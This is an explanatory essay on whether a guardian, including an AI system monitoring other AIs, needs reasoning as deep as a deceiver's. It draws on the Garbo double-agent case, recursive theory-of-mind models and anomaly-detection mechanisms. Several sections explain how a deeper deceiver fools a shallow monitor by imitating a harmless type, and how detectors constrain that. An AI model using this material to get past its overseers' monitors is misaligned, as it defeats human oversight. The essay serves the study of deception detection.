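# Does catching a strategic deceiver require a guardian that reasons as deeply as the deceiver?

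## What the dispute is about

Strategic deception is planned behaviour meant to make another party hold a false belief and act on it to the deceiver's benefit. Spies, embezzlers, poker players and armies all practise it. A guardian is a person, organisation or AI system whose task is to detect and stop deceivers. The dispute is over how much a guardian has to understand about the deceiver's mind. It matters for proposals to use AI systems to guard against other AI systems, because a guardian that must plan as skilfully as the systems it watches may be as dangerous as they are.

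The wartime double agent Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, shows the difficulty. According to *Agent GARBO*, the British security service MI5's account of its own operation, Pujol, a Spaniard, got himself recruited by German intelligence in 1941 by offering to spy in England. From 1942 the British controlled him while he appeared to work for the Germans. With his British case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters to the Germans, some containing true information. In November 1942 one letter described a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, bound for the Allied landings in North Africa. The British timed it to arrive too late to be useful, and the Germans replied that his reports were "magnificent". On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo falsely reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the real attack would come in the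 Pas de Calais. The German command believed him and kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August.

In a slightly simplified version of the story, an agent sends true reports for a year and false ones on the day that matters, and two German officers review his file.

One of them practises pattern detection, which means flagging behaviour that is abnormal or matches a known sign, without asking what it is for. He scores each report against later events, and the score climbs for a year. He also looks for anomalies, which are observations that would be improbable if the agent were what he claims to be. The real Garbo supplied at least one when he reported from Lisbon, before he had ever seen Britain, that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. But the false message of 9 June might not have stood out, because it fit Hitler's existing belief that the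 Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place.

His colleague practises intent modelling, which means explaining behaviour by the goals, beliefs and plans of whoever produces it. He asks what the British would send if they controlled this agent. Presumably they would send true information that did them little harm, then use the trust it earned for a single deception. On that reasoning, a year of accurate reports is almost no evidence of honesty, since a controlled spy would send them too. When the June message comes in, he asks who gains if the divisions stay put. This is a better question than his colleague's, but it doesn't settle the matter. An honest spy who believed in the Allies' phantom army in Kent would have sent the same message, and an officer who distrusts every report that might help the enemy will soon have ruled out all his agents.

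### Deception and intent

Most formal definitions of deception refer to intent. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosopher's definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The paper translates this definition into a structural causal game, which is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what causes what and who can observe what.

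Their main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. A target sees this move and chooses whether to attack, earning 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for bluffing by defending, so every signaller defends. The target never attacks, because it knows that nine in ten signallers are strong.

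Is the weak signaller deceiving the target? Ward and his co-authors apply three conditions.

- The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision. The test is to imagine that the target was never going to attack anyway. A weak signaller would then retreat and collect 3 points, so preventing the attack was its reason for defending.
- The target believes something false. Belief here is a matter of conduct: the target acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently had it known otherwise.
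- The signaller does not believe the falsehood itself.

The bluff meets all three conditions. A submarine crew that honestly reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel does not meet the first, even if the listener ends up misled. A tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in when it was out does not meet the third.

A guardian need not look for intent just because intent is in the definition of deception. Whether a banknote is forged depends largely on what its maker intended, but a cashier can still catch a forgery by the feel of the paper. A guardian can likewise rely on something that tends to accompany deception. Ward and colleagues warn that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. Their war game also shows that understanding the motive may not help. The target can know exactly why a weak signaller would defend and be no better off, since strong signallers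 defend too. It needs evidence of the signaller's strength, such as a scout's count of its guns.

Intent is harder to avoid when testing whether a detector works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that such tests need examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They adapt a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Only the poker player is a clear case of strategic deception, and telling the dog's behaviour from the poker player's requires claims about beliefs and goals. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, for example, that suggests a habit.

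Other researchers prefer to define deception by its effects rather than by intention. *AI Deception* (2025) proposes that a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This makes deception easier to measure, but the definition still refers to mental states, because one of its conditions compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's own.

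### Noticing, explaining, responding

Dealing with a deceiver involves three tasks that arguments about detection often conflate: noticing that something is wrong, working out who is deceiving and why, and responding well. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. A German clerk who queried the Glasgow wine would have noticed that something was wrong, but he wouldn't have known whether Pujol was a British agent, a swindler inventing reports for money or a careless observer. (When Pujol wrote that line, he was working alone and making everything up.) Even if the clerk had found the right explanation, he would still have had to choose between dropping Pujol and keeping him on while taking his reports to mean the opposite of what they said.

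American military doctrine makes similar distinctions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the manual on military deception, splits "counterdeception" into detecting an adversary's deception, confirming it, and countering or exploiting it. Detection is mainly the job of the intelligence agencies, while a commander's staff analyses the suspected deception and proposes what to do. The manual's first step in detection is to learn the adversary's doctrine, techniques and past practice. Defenders therefore need some knowledge of the enemy before they notice a deception, although knowing an enemy's habits is much less than reconstructing a particular plan.

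A guardian may also be able to detect deception without explaining it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated players that cannot model a more sophisticated opponent but can notice when its behaviour doesn't match their expectations. They detect that they are being deceived "even if they cannot understand how", and can then punish the opponent, for instance by quitting a game at some loss to themselves. Whether that is a good response depends on how much they lose. Dismissing what looks like your best source in England on a hunch is a much greater loss than quitting a round of a game.

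### Three things "depth" can mean

The claim that a guardian must reason as deeply as the deceiver is ambiguous, because "deeply" has at least three meanings.

Depth of reasoning can mean depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "I think that you think that I think" a reasoner can handle. Mentalising, or theory of mind, is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. A German officer who takes the double agent Garbo's reports at face value is reasoning at a shallow level. One who asks what the British want him to believe is reasoning more deeply, and one who asks what the British expect a suspicious officer to conclude is reasoning more deeply still. Theorists have formalised these layers as a hierarchy in which each player models opponents as shallower than itself.

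Depth can also mean how far ahead someone plans. In experiments with a trust game, an investor receives $20 in each of ten rounds and decides how much to send to a trustee. The model of the game in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* has one number for a player's level of theory of mind and another for the planning horizon, which is how many rounds ahead the player works out the consequences. A player can be high on one and low on the other. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* interprets the horizon as the capacity to carry a consistent strategy through to the end. Garbo's handlers needed a long horizon, because they spent two years building up trust before June 1944.

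The remaining meaning of "deeply" is breadth of knowledge. Anyone who had spent a winter in Glasgow could have recognized Pujol's remark about wine as false, without a theory of British intentions or a plan. MI5 notes that the Germans seem to have known as little about Glaswegian drinking habits as Pujol did.

Guardians are said to need comparable strategic depth, meaning the ability to mentalise and plan at least as deeply as the deceiver. This doesn't include breadth of knowledge, so catching a deceiver by knowing more facts doesn't show that a guardian needs strategic depth.

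### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Any guardian, whatever its method, will miss some deceivers and accuse some honest parties. A hit is a deceiver the guardian flags, and a false alarm is an honest party it flags. The base rate is the share of deceivers among all the parties it examines. When the base rate is low, even a guardian that rarely makes mistakes can produce more false alarms than hits.

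In an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of loyal staff would flag 8 spies and about 100 loyal employees. A flagged employee would therefore have about a 7% chance of being a spy.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is 80 times as likely as a loyal employee to fail the test (80% against 1%), so failing it raises the odds to 80 to 999, which is still low because the starting odds were so low.

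The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has a similar example, also with 10 spies among 10,000 employees but with a much weaker test. The committee calculated results for two polygraph settings, one set to catch most spies and the other to avoid flagging most loyal staff.

| Test | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Spies as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
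| Worked example (80% hits, 1% false alarms) | 8 of 10 | about 100 | about 7% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 of 10 | 39 | about 5% |

The committee based these polygraph figures on a higher accuracy than the research gave it reason to expect. It concluded that screening at the US Department of Energy's laboratories involved an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many threats.

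One remedy is to give everyone on the list of 108 a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about six of the spies and one loyal employee would remain on the list. Doctors screen for some diseases this way. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and advised using a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation. It also worried about countermeasures, particularly by people who pose a serious threat and have the motive and resources to use them. A spy who has trained to beat one test may well beat the other, in which case the errors would not be independent.

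None of this favours intent modelling over pattern detection. An officer who reads intentions also has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, though they are usually unmeasured, and the same calculation applies if he examines 10,000 people.

### The three positions

One camp holds that a guardian can detect a planned deception only by modelling the deceiver's intentions and plans, since a competent deceiver will plan to look normal. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) lean this way in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, where they write that detecting machine deception arguably requires "a model of how machines may deceive".

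Others argue that a guardian only has to notice departures from normal behaviour, because pretence is hard to sustain and eventually produces anomalies. On this view, the guardian needs to know what honest behaviour looks like but doesn't need to understand the deceiver's reasons.

Others say that well-chosen rules and random checks make the question unimportant, because they limit what a deceiver can gain from any plan. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes similar research, which suggests that auditors may prevent fraud simply by signalling how they intend to audit.

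These camps sometimes have different tasks in mind. Someone who trusts anomalies to reveal that something is wrong can also accept that finding out who is behind it takes a theory of the culprit's aims. The auditing example also requires strategic reasoning, though at an earlier stage, because an auditor choosing which plan to announce has to consider how a dishonest manager would react to it.

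## The case that a guardian must reason as deeply as the deceiver

The case for a guardian that reasons as deeply as the deceiver rests on a formal argument as well as the intuition that it takes a schemer to catch a schemer. According to the argument, a reasoner with few layers of "I think that you think" cannot accurately model one with more, and will mistake the deeper opponent for something else. Alon and colleagues use this argument to construct a deception that succeeds against a victim who makes no reasoning errors.

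### The hypothesis a guardian cannot hold

The argument belongs to the interactive POMDP framework, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world, such as a robot looking for a door in the dark. The robot gives every possible position a probability, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading, and takes the step with the highest expected long-run payoff.

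In the interactive version, the things a player can't see include other players' minds. It has to estimate each opponent's type, which combines what the opponent wants with what it believes. But some of the opponent's beliefs are about the first player, who has beliefs about the opponent, and so on forever. To stop the regress, every player gets a finite level. Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1:

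- A level −1 player has no model of anyone. It reacts to other players as it would to the weather.
- A level 0 player assumes that everyone else is at level −1, and tries to work out what they want.
- A level 1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0. It keeps track of what they believe as well as what they want, so it can plan to change their beliefs.
- In general, a level k player assumes that its opponents are at level k − 1.

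After each move by the opponent, the player updates its list of possible types:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability of that type × probability that such a type would make this move

This rule only moves probability among the types on the list. A type that isn't on the list starts at zero and stays there, because updating multiplies its starting probability. If the opponent is at level k + 1, a level-k player will never discover this by updating, however long it watches. The probability will concentrate on whichever wrong explanation fits best.

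A level k guardian can't add a level k + 1 deceiver to its list of possible types, because that deceiver has a complete model of the guardian. To represent the deceiver, the guardian would have to represent a copy of its own mind, including its list of types, which would include the deceiver again. Alon and colleagues say that all recursive models of other minds have this limitation, and they conclude that shallow players are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones.

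Taken literally, the argument implies that a guardian must reason more deeply than the deceiver. A guardian at the same level assumes that the deceiver is one level lower, so it is still wrong. Alon and colleagues define the harm a deception does to its victim by comparing the victim's choice with that of a player one level above the deceiver. The argument doesn't imply that any particular deceiver is unbeatable, since a designer who knows that the deceiver is at level 1 can build a guardian at level 2. But a guardian rarely knows how deeply its opponent reasons.

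### Correct reasoning, wrong conclusion

Alon and colleagues show how this works in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three kinds of sender. One makes any of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. The other two are greedy, one wanting to keep at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. A greedy sender opens with an offer close to zero and raises it only when the receiver refuses.

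The receiver should respond differently to each kind of sender. Refusing a greedy sender is worthwhile because it raises the next offer. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on what the receiver did, so refusing only loses money, and a receiver who believes the sender is random should accept every offer. The receiver did well against these three senders in the simulations. It usually recognised the type from the first few offers, and it got the greedy senders to offer more.

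Then Alon and colleagues introduced a level 1 sender, which is just as greedy but can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It worked out that it would do best if the receiver mistook it for a random sender, so it opened with a fairly generous offer and then cut its offers sharply.

Some illustrative numbers show why the receiver fell for this. Suppose the opening offer is half the money, and the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a probability of one third. A random sender offers half about 9% of the time (1 in 11). Suppose a greedy sender does so by accident 0.5% of the time. The offer is then about 18 times as likely from a random sender as from a greedy one, so the odds that the sender is random rise from 1:2 to about 9:1, a probability of about 90%.

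The receiver reasons correctly here. Among the senders it knows about, a generous opening nearly always comes from the random one. The low offers that follow don't rule out a random sender, which is as likely to make a low offer as any other offer. Low offers also fit a greedy sender, but in the simulation the receiver rated the random sender as more likely in all 12 rounds.

On average, the deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the deceiver's minimum was a tenth of the money, and 70% more when it was half. These figures measure the error in the receiver's forecast, not how much more the deceiver earned than it would have by bargaining openly. Alon and colleagues found much the same pattern in a zero-sum game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables applies and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves.

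A German officer reviewing the double agent Garbo's file could have made the same mistake. If he had considered only whether a loyal agent had good or bad sources, scoring the reports more carefully would only have made him surer that Garbo's sources were good.

However, the trick requires a suitable disguise. The level 1 sender profited because the receiver's list of possible types included a harmless one, from which it would accept anything. Alon and colleagues expect deception whenever the victim would treat some other type more generously than the deceiver's real one. This condition holds in many situations, but it also suggests that a victim could protect itself without reasoning more deeply, by being less generous towards the types that are easiest to imitate.

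The case for depth is also partly circular. Alon and colleagues give four conditions for a deceptive policy, and one is that the deceiver is at a higher level than the victim, so every successful deceiver is deeper than its victim by definition. But deception doesn't always need a difference in depth, since the bluff in Ward and colleagues' war game works even on a target who understands the motive for it. The shallow receiver in the ultimatum game also has some defense, because it can notice that it is earning less than its theory predicts.

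### What knowledge of the plan is worth

The intent-modelling camp also has a statistical argument, which doesn't mention minds. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Here these are that a person is honest, or that the person is carrying out one particular plan. Suppose a guardian knows how probable each possible set of observations is under both. Of all the tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most deceivers raises the alarm when this ratio is high enough:

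probability of the observations if the plan is under way ÷ probability of the observations if the person is honest

The bottom half of the ratio depends on knowing normal behaviour, which pattern detection relies on, and the top half depends on knowing what a deceiver following the plan would do. A guardian who has only the bottom half can't calculate the best test.

A hypothetical security service illustrates the size of this disadvantage. It tracks 100 independent indicators for each employee, such as spending, travel and requests for files. The service scales them so that each follows a normal distribution among loyal staff, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A spy's plan raises exactly one indicator by 3 standard deviations. The service will tolerate false alarms for 5% of loyal staff.

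An analyst who knows which indicator the plan must move can ignore the other 99. He raises the alarm if that one goes above 1.64, and he catches 91% of spies. A colleague who doesn't know has to watch all 100, and with so many indicators, some loyal employee is always having a strange month. To keep false alarms at 5%, he has to set the line for each indicator at 3.28. The spy's indicator then crosses it only 39% of the time. (One of the other 99 sometimes crosses the line by luck, which brings his total to about 42%.)

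| What the analyst knows | Alarm line | Caught with a shift of 3 | Caught with a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which indicator will move | 1.64 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| Which group of 10 it is in | 2.57 | 67% | 99% |
| Only that one of the 100 will move | 3.28 | 39% | 96% |

*The percentages are the chance that the spy's own indicator crosses the line.*

So even partial knowledge of the plan helps. Narrowing the possibilities to 10 indicators recovers about half of what an analyst loses by not knowing the plan. This knowledge matters most when the plan is subtle, as competent deceivers' plans presumably are, and matters little when the plan requires a large departure from normal behaviour.

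But an analyst who confidently watches the wrong indicator because his theory is wrong catches only 5% of spies, no better than picking 5% of the staff at random. With a shift of 3, watching one indicator beats watching all 100 only if the theory behind the choice is right more than about 43% of the time. If the plan moves none of the indicators, the ratio is always 1 and no analyst can do better than chance, however well he understands the spy.

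The Neyman-Pearson result also doesn't specify where the knowledge comes from. It could come from reasoning about the enemy's aims, but a captured manual, a defector or a file of old cases might do as well, and none of these requires much depth of mentalising. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), a game-theoretic model of how deceivers and their victims evolve, contains an argument against relying on old cases, namely that different deceivers tell different stories, so no individual ever collects more than a handful of similar ones. That seems right for a private person who meets a few swindlers in a lifetime, but it is less convincing for a bank or an intelligence service, which can pool the experience of thousands of people.

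An analyst who relies on a file of old cases can't keep up with a deceiver who knows what is in it. If a spy learns that the service watches travel, he will choose a plan that shows up in spending instead. The analyst then has to work out what the spy thinks the service is watching, which again requires layers of mentalising.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

People who think guardians need a model of the deceiver sometimes cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A guardian is a kind of regulator, so the title seems to imply that a good guardian must be a model of the deceiver.

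The theorem proves something narrower. A system can be in various states, and the regulator picks a response to each. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is low when the same few outcomes keep occurring.

Suppose that in a certain state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. If A is at least as common as B overall, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing A in that state. So the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses might lead to that outcome, but switching between them would be needless complication, so the simplest of the best regulators uses one response per state. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that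 function a model.

Critics object that this is a very thin sense of "model". The theorem requires only a rule that assigns a response to each state. A doorman who stops people with red badges and admits people with green ones has such a rule, even if he doesn't know why anyone has a red badge or what they would do inside. The response can also be the same for every state. If locking the vault is the best response every night, a guard who always locks it has a "model" of the burglars in the theorem's sense, though he may never have thought about them.

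The theorem also defines a good regulator oddly, as one that makes outcomes predictable, so a guard who lets in every burglar would count as good. The bigger problem here is that the proof lets the regulator choose a separate response for each state, as though it could see which state the system was in. A guardian facing a deceiver can't see the state. The theorem therefore describes what a guardian should do once it knows who is deceiving it. It gives little support to the claim that the guardian needs a theory of the deceiver's mind to find that out.

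### Arms races in simulated societies

Simulations give the intent-modelling camp better evidence. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) introduces an Evolutionary Deception Game, in which members of an artificial society have different levels of theory of mind. Some members deceive and others investigate deception. In evolutionary games of this kind, successful strategies spread through the population at the expense of less successful ones, and researchers look at which come to dominate.

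Higher levels of theory of mind affected deceivers and investigators differently. The society went through a cycle of dominance that the paper describes as an arms race, where investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Population size and the amount of social learning also influenced which strategies won.

The recursion argument predicts this extra level. But dominance in a population doesn't measure how often a guardian catches deceivers. Investigators could dominate a society in which many deceptions succeed, or lose ground in one where they catch most deceivers but use too many resources doing so.

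Results like this also depend on how much power the modeller gives to a deeper mind. In the model in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, a player can deceive an opponent if and only if she can read his preferences while hiding her own, and a player at a higher cognitive level knows whether her deception has worked before she has to act. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions give the higher types "a clear advantage", which would be weaker if successful deceivers had less power. So we can't use the model to estimate how large the benefit of depth is.

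Schulz et al. (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, simulate buyers and sellers who have a recursive theory of mind. The buyers' choices reveal information about their preferences, which the sellers can exploit. The buyers were only trying to maximise their rewards, but they learned to make choices that revealed less. The sellers became suspicious in turn, and learned to reinterpret or discard the buyers' signals.

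Discarding signals effectively protects the seller from lies, but the seller also loses any true information the choices contained. A guardian that reasons deeply can therefore avoid a false belief and still not learn the truth.

### Diminishing returns

The evidence suggests that extra layers of mentalising bring diminishing returns, so deceivers and guardians don't have reason to keep adding them indefinitely. First-order theory of mind means reasoning about what someone else believes or wants, and second-order means reasoning about what they believe about someone else's beliefs, including one's own. In simulated competitive games, Harmen de Weerd and colleagues found that players with first-order or second-order theory of mind beat shallower opponents, while further layers added little.

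In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) limit their system to second-order theory of mind because of findings like these. In their computer game, soldiers from rival teams share a map without knowing who is on which side. A red soldier wins by shooting a general whom the blue soldiers are trying to rescue.

One situation in the game shows why second-order reasoning is useful. A red soldier is aiming at the general while a blue soldier watches. If the blue soldier knows that the red soldier can see the general, the shot gives the red soldier away. If the blue soldier doesn't know that the general is there, the shot may look harmless. So the red soldier has to consider what the blue soldier thinks the red soldier knows. A fourth or fifth layer of reasoning would not obviously add anything.

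During training, Aitchison and colleagues gave red soldiers a bonus for moves that would make a Bayesian observer less likely to think they were red. The bonus made them better at deceiving the others and at the game. To calculate the bonus, each soldier's neural network had a separate module that predicted what other players believed. The researchers discarded this module after training, so the finished deceivers played without it.

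A deceiver can apparently behave as though it were reasoning two layers deep without a dedicated mechanism for doing so, because the reasoning went into its training, although the rest of the network may have learned some version of it. A guardian might learn good responses in the same way. In that case, whoever designs the training would need to reason that deeply, but the guardian would not.

Evolution may also have limited how deeply we reason about other minds. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared the evolutionary success of players of differing sophistication. They found that highly sophisticated players can't fully exploit simpler ones in competition, because deeper reasoning carries an informational disadvantage. Presumably a player with a more elaborate model of its opponent has more to infer from the same few moves. Cooperation favoured the less sophisticated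 players. Their explanation for our limited theory of mind therefore doesn't depend on large brains being a biological burden.

People seem to stop at about the same depth of reasoning as the simulations. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (2025), Top, de Weerd and colleagues reported an experiment with a variant of rock-paper-scissors that has 24 actions arranged in a circle. A player scores by choosing the action exactly one step ahead of the other player's. Before each round, one player announces an action, and can then keep to it or play something else. Keeping to it lets both players cooperate, which is faster and earns more points. Most participants lied anyway, and they usually used no more than second-order theory of mind.

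This evidence makes the demand for depth easier to meet, though it doesn't refute it. If human deceivers rarely reason beyond two layers, a guardian that must go one layer deeper needs about three. And if further layers add little, a guardian that stops at three shouldn't lose much to a rare deceiver who goes further. Reasoning more deeply than necessary also has dangers, including what Alon calls "paranoid-like overmentalisation" in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*.

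Still, these games are short, have fixed rules, and measure only depth of mentalising. They don't show that the benefits of planning further ahead, which Garbo's handlers relied on, run out so quickly.

A guardian with theory of mind may also fail to use it well. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) propose theory of mind as a defence for artificial agents that receive hostile messages from others in a shared environment. Alon and colleagues summarise related work by Piazza and colleagues, which found that such defences have limits that depend on the setting. Deceivers do well when their targets play in a fixed way, learn with a bias or behave irrationally. An accurate theory of the deceiver is little help to a guardian that keeps making predictable moves. In her 2026 dissertation, *Deception and Deception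 Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza writes that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents.

Alon and colleagues add that the defence Piazza and colleagues studied assumes the victim can infer the deceiver's intentions well enough to tell deceptive behaviour from honest behaviour. The victim loses that ability when the deceiver reasons more deeply. Theory of mind is therefore most reliable against deceivers who reason less deeply than the guardian, and a guardian that can't be sure it reasons more deeply than the deceiver needs some other way to tell that something is wrong.

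## The case that spotting anomalies is enough

A guardian can also look for flaws in a disguise without knowing the plan behind it. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British wartime intelligence, and Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, both argued that an imitation always differs somewhere from the real thing. If it matched in every respect, it would be the real thing. An inflatable tank looks right from the air but leaves no tracks. The deceiver can fake the tracks, but the tank still burns no fuel, and faking fuel deliveries requires lorries that somebody may count.

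Many deceptions give the guardian two chances to notice something wrong. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) divides deception into hiding information and presenting false information. An army that moves its tanks south while pretending to keep them in the north has to hide the real tanks and fake their presence in the north, and it can make mistakes in either task.

Some flaws appear only when someone puts several facts together. *A framework for quashing deflection and plausibility mirages*, an essay by a defence lawyer, gives the example of a client whose phone was at the scene of a crime. He claims that someone stole it that day, which is possible but hard to believe if the phone also spent the day at all his usual haunts.

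In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) summarise Jones's advice for finding such flaws. Analysts should examine an oddity through several channels, such as photographs and intercepted radio, and at both finer and coarser resolution. They should check how much the data vary as well as the average, since a faker who gets the average right may forget that real figures fluctuate. They should also run experiments that force the enemy to reveal information. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Americans wanted to confirm that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. The garrison sent an unencrypted radio message that it was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water.

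But Stech and Elsässer write that analysts often overlook anomalies, blame them on gaps or errors in collection, or fail to connect them with deception. A single false report, like Pujol's about the Glasgow wine, may not show whether its author is a double agent or just greedy. A coordinated deception should produce a consistent pattern across many reports and sources, while a greedy agent's lies are unlikely to. So even if every deception contains a flaw, somebody still has to notice it and take it seriously. Whaley's historical data offer some evidence of how often that happens.

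### Detecting a deceiver without understanding him

Alon and colleagues turned the search for flaws into an algorithm, the Aleph mechanism, and gave it to the shallow receiver that the deceiver had exploited in the ultimatum game. They compare the deceiver to a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The parasite may look enough like an ant to fool the guards, but it eats when it should be working.

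Under Bayes' rule, the receiver always favoured one of its three types, even when all of them fitted badly. The Aleph mechanism instead checks each type against that type's own standard, so all three can fail.

One check is a typicality test. For each known type, the receiver works out how often that type should take each action, and compares this with what the sender has done. The type passes if, for every action:

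|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

The number δ sets how much deviation the receiver tolerates. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the receiver is testing whether a die is fair. In 6,000 rolls, a fair die should show each face about 1,000 times. It passes if every face comes up between 900 and 1,100 times, which nearly always happens. In six rolls, it passes only if every face comes up exactly once, which happens 1.5% of the time. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change as the game goes on.

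Counting works for a sender that behaves the same way in every round, like the random one, but not for a greedy sender, whose offers depend on what the receiver has already refused. For such cases the mechanism uses gzip, a common program for compressing files. gzip replaces repeated material with short references to an earlier copy, so a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a jumbled one. Every round, the receiver simulates many games against each known type, compresses each simulated sequence of offers, and records how much it shrank. Then it compresses the real sequence. With δ at 0.1, a type passes if the real sequence's compression ratio lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated ones. This measure is crude with only 12 offers to compress, but it catches a sender that keeps repeating the same low offer.

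A sender could still vary its offers while keeping them all low, so there is also a reward test. The receiver simulates how much it should have earned from each type of sender and checks whether its total so far is in the expected range. Another number, ω, sets the cut-offs in the same way. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver that accepts everything should earn about 6 units in 12 rounds. If ω is 0.1, the total has to be between roughly 4.6 and 7.4. A deceiver that offered half once and then a tenth 11 times would pay only 1.6 and fail. As designed, the test also fails a sender that pays too much.

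A type that fails either test in any round is excluded for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that players can't change type partway through. So if a deceiver acts like a greedy sender for a few rounds and is ruled out as a random one, it can't go back to posing as random.

Once no type is left, the receiver knows that it is facing something outside its model of the world. It doesn't know what the sender wants or how the trick works, so it stops using its beliefs to plan. In the ultimatum game it refuses every later offer, a policy called grim trigger, and both players earn nothing from then on. (In zero-sum games it switches to minimax play, which limits the damage the worst possible opponent could do.)

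Grim trigger does a lot of harm when it is carried out, so its main value is as a threat. The deceiver can simulate the receiver, so it knows what will trigger the punishment and what will follow. This defence therefore works best against opponents who think ahead. A deceiver that reasons too shallowly to foresee the punishment would set it off, and both sides would lose.

### How the deceivers adapted

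The two greedy deceivers in Alon and colleagues' simulations still posed as random senders, but doing so now cost them more. The reward test stopped them from making only low offers, and the typicality test forced them to vary their offers. At one setting (δ = 0.1, ω = 0.3), the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The deceiver that wanted to keep at least half the money played only when the settings were lenient, and otherwise withdrew. Convincingly imitating a random sender means giving away half the money on average, which would have left this deceiver with no more than its minimum. The deceiver that wanted only a tenth could imitate a random sender quite well and still keep more than its minimum. It did so until the tests would have forced it to make unprofitable offers, then set off the mechanism and ended the game.

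A narrower gap didn't always make the receiver richer. When it faced the less greedy deceiver, some combinations of settings barely affected the receiver's income, but others cut it by more than half compared with having no defence. Alon and colleagues describe the result as more equitable "if potentially less lucrative".

Under strict settings, the mechanism also flagged honest random senders as deceptive because of ordinary runs of luck, and the receiver only lost money by refusing their offers. The setting that reduced the income ratio by more than 40% looks risky in this respect. With ω at 0.3, the receiver accepts only the middle 40% of the totals that a random sender would produce, so an honest random sender should fail the reward test more than half the time by the last round. (The paper is inconsistent about which values of ω are strict, so this calculation follows its pseudocode.)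 Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that the best one against one sender was not the best against the others.

The mechanism can also help a deceiver. In the zero-sum game, a level 1 player tried to mislead its opponent about which payoff table applied. A level 2 opponent saw through the bluff and took 2 points from it in every round. The players didn't learn their payoffs until the end, so the level 1 player could rely only on the typicality test. When the test showed that its opponent was not behaving like a level 0 player, it switched to minimax play, which in this game resembles playing honestly. The opponent adapted, and both players then earned zero. So guardians at more than one level of the hierarchy can use anomalies to protect themselves from a deeper opponent.

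These are toy games, however, and the receiver has advantages that few guardians have. It has an exact model of every honest type, which it can run as often as it likes to learn what normal behaviour looks like. It also meets the same sender 12 times, so it can collect evidence and threaten to withhold future cooperation. A real guardian's model of honest people is usually wrong somewhere, and those errors can make honest behaviour look anomalous. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that an overactive mechanism could produce something like paranoia in a player that reasons very little about other minds. They propose replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence. In 2026, Alon still listed the work as under review.

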